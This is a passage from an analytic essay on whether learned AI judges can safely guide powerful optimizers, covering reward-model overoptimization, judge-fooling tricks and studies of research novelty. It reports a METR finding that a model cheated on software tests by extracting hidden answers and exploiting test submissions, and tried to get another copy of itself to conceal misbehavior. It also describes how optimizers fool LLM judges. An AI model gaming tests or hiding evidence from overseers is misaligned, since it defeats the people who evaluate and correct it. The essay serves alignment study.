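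Barnett answered that he had never attributed that expectation to him. In a summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, a third participant said that complexity mattered because nobody could expect to hit such a small target by chance, and that language models have made the target easy to name, since a short piece of code can now tell an optimizer to ask GPT what is good. A critic replied that a short piece of code can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this solves the problem. The comparison seems a little unfair, because a stranger would lack the context for most decisions and couldn't keep up with thousands an hour, whereas a model could be built into the optimizer and check every step.

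An AI will probably learn to understand people more easily than it will learn to care about them. If it has false beliefs about people, it will make bad predictions, and training will correct those beliefs. But an AI that understands people perfectly can predict equally well whether or not it cares about them, so training on prediction alone won't correct indifference. Developers therefore have to train for motivation separately, and they can reward only the behavior they observe.

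Nate Soares, also of MIRI, added in an exchange with Barnett that answering moral questions as well as a person does is the easier part. Almost anyone can say that a woman in labor needs an ambulance if the car has a flat tire. The harder part is picking out a goal that stays good when a very capable system pursues it as hard as it can, and Soares doesn't think ordinary people can do this directly either.

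Barnett thinks that standard is unreasonable, because the story about the burning building seemed to require only the judgments its wisher would have made. He is probably right about the story. But Soares's standard is the relevant one for a judge that a powerful optimizer will try to satisfy, because the optimizer's safety doesn't depend on how much its critics used to ask for.

### A model that got the answers another way

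A June 2026 report by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, bears on whether capable models pursue the task they were given. METR was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids (METR, 2026).

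| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and it doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. The long estimates would be uncertain even without the cheating, because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more.

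OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A defender of learned values could say that the model cheated because it misunderstood the rules, and METR warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, but the attempts at concealment are hard to explain as a misunderstanding. The simplest reading is that the model could tell what its users wanted and sometimes did something else, as Yudkowsky's distinction allows.

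This evidence doesn't refute Barnett's narrower claim, since a model that cheats can still accurately identify cheating when asked. Designers might therefore let one model act and another judge, but they would still have to worry about what the acting model learns from being judged. METR was reassured that the undesirable behavior was so easy to see, but wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

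### Letting a language model choose what is interesting

An agent can use learning progress to identify which tasks it is getting better at, but not which are worth getting better at. After learning to collect one piece of wood, it could practice collecting two, then three, then four. *OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, was an early direct test of whether a language model could judge which tasks are worth learning. The researchers expected language models to have absorbed a sense of what people find interesting from the large amount of human writing they were trained on, even though nobody has managed to define what makes something interesting.

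They gave the language model a list of tasks an agent could already do and asked which other tasks would be interesting to learn next. The agent then concentrated on tasks that were both interesting by this standard and learnable. In a simpler game similar to *Minecraft*, agents trained this way did better than agents guided by learning progress alone, which spent much of their time on trivial variations.

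This supports the idea that a learned judge can recognize the recolored level of a video game without a definition of the intermediate amount of variety people want. But the test was easy, because the researchers had put the dull tasks into the game themselves, many of them obvious numerical repeats, and nothing in the experiment was optimized to get a dull task past the judge.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removed the fixed set of tasks. A language model invents new tasks and writes the code for them. In a second check after each task is written, the system finds the most similar tasks in its archive, and a model judges whether the new one is interesting by comparison, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. This check helps because the model that invents tasks can't process the whole archive at once, and judging an idea is often easier than having one. The researchers compare it to a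 scientist checking the literature before publishing.

Comparing each task only with its nearest neighbors could miss repetition on a larger scale, such as a thousand puzzles generated from one short recipe. The Guide that Bailey and colleagues used in 2026 was tested under harder conditions than either version of OMNI, because a setter earned reward from the Guide's scores. However, the Guide relied on instructions written with the setter's tricks in mind.

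### The best plan according to the judge

Grace's comparison with faces is weaker when a system searches for the highest score. A program that generates faces draws typical ones. If researchers instead adjust an image until part of an image-recognition network responds as strongly as possible, without further restrictions, they tend to get noise and fine meaningless patterns. The network may be excellent at recognizing cats in photographs, yet the image it scores as most cat-like looks nothing like a cat. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, with a learned concept as the proxy.

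A small calculation shows how optimizing for a good judge's scores can go wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100 plans for a person's day is excellent, and the judge recognizes all of these. Another 1 in 1,000 is worthless but has a quirk that makes the judge score it above every excellent plan. The judge scores all other plans below the excellent ones. An optimizer draws a number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

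| Plans the optimizer compares | Chance that its choice is excellent | Chance that its choice is an overrated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 57% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Every row uses the same judge. The chance of an excellent day peaks at about 72%, when the optimizer compares roughly 240 plans, and is lower when it compares more. Anyone who tested the judge with a hundred plans at a time would be pleased with it and have reason to expect a wider search to do even better.

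Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a curve of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected a language model's answers by an imitator's score and checked them against the original. The imitator's score kept rising. The original's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. When they chose the best of *n* answers, the gain in the original's score closely followed

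gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones, so it measures the amount of optimization. The constant α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how strongly the errors build up. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log *d* replacing *d* inside the brackets. Larger imitators trained on more comparisons reached higher peaks, so a better judge tolerates more optimization.

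Choosing the best of *n* answers also satisfies the limit of a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, so an optimizer can stay within that limit and still be well past the peak. The experiment is limited as evidence about people because it used a reward model in their place. If that model shared blind spots with the models trained to imitate it, the decline could begin earlier with real people.

These results are now several years old, and developers often use much more capable language models as judges, but an optimizer can still find ways to fool them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to earn reward with empty openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. Several widely used judges often accepted such replies, and sometimes even a lone punctuation mark, as correct answers. Training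 a judge on examples of this trick made it much harder to fool in this way, but doing so amounts to adding another item to the list of forbidden solutions.

Those judges were comparing answers with a known solution, which is one of the easiest kinds of judging. Creative writing has no such solution. In 2025 the scholar and writer Christoph Heilig complained that GPT-5's fiction was full of striking images that made no sense, and reported that language models gave high ratings to nonsense written in that style. He suspected that OpenAI had trained the model against an AI judge of style. Outsiders can't confirm this, and the images could have another cause. But one would expect such images from a model optimized against a judge that had learned how original prose looks but not how it affects readers.

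### Ideas that looked new on paper

Perhaps the judges fail because they are machines, and human experts would do better. In an unusually careful 2024 test of expert judgments of novelty, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 specialists in language processing each write a research idea, and had a language model produce ideas on the same topics. They put all the ideas into a common format and style, then had 79 specialists review them without knowing which were the model's. On a scale from 1 to 10, the humans' ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the model's 5.64. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

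An optimizer rewarded for novel research would therefore benefit from giving the work to the model. Yet when the team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. A reviewer who saw only one of the ideas could think it was new, even though most were repeats.

In a second study, published in 2025, the team randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. Other specialists then reviewed the results. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Forty-three projects are too few to settle which source is better, but the larger drop in scores for the model's ideas is good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated them.

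Part of the problem is that people were judging descriptions of projects, which leave out the experiments that turn out to be impossible and the baseline that already does as well. A model trained on those judgments would miss the same problems. It would probably also overrate a description of a thrilling day, because most human writing about unfamiliar lives comes from people who haven't lived them. Designers could train the model on how things turned out, but this is slower and more expensive, and for a plan that takes forty years, it may be impossible to do in time.

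### When is a learned judge more than a list?

A judge meets the test for a constraint if its verdicts follow from what makes the ingredient good and also exclude bad cases that nobody had named. Designers can check the first requirement by changing one detail at a time. For example, they could describe an afternoon in which a woman learns parity from a Rubik's Cube. The score should drop if her memory of the lesson is erased overnight. It shouldn't change if they keep the lesson and only make the prose more exciting, because a judge that responds to the prose has learned how people write about novelty. A judge that responds to the lesson in a wide range of such pairs has probably learned something about why novelty matters.

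To check the second requirement, designers would freeze the judge, let a strong optimizer search for plans that it rates highly, and ask people who had no part in the training to examine those plans. The search should be at least as wide as the optimizer's search in use, since the judge in the table looks fine until the search gets wide. If the plans are bad and the designers retrain the judge on them, they have to run the search again. If each round turns up a new kind of failure, the judge is a list of prohibitions stored in billions of numbers. It is longer than any list a person could write, which is useful, but nobody can read it to see what it omits.

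Some of Grace's defenders would reply that a judge that keeps learning can keep up with the optimizer. That works as long as people can still recognize the failures and supply the corrections. It also depends on where the corrections come from, because an optimizer that can influence people's approval can influence the training data.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather give an AI goals like accepting correction, having little impact and optimizing mildly than a model's representation of how people talk about morality. He thought the training text lacked those goals because people don't have them. Someone objected, correctly, that people do write about them. A model may well be able to identify plans that are drastic or hard to undo even when it can't determine whether they are good.

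A learned judge also works better as a filter than as a score to maximize. In the example above, it rates the excellent plans correctly and overrates a tenth as many worthless ones. If the optimizer picks at random among the plans that score at least as well as an excellent one, about 91% of its choices are excellent, whether it searched a thousand plans or a billion. That figure holds only while the plans come from an ordinary source, such as what people would suggest for themselves. If the optimizer writes the plans and is rewarded for each one that passes, it can learn to put the quirk that makes the judge overrate a plan into all of them.
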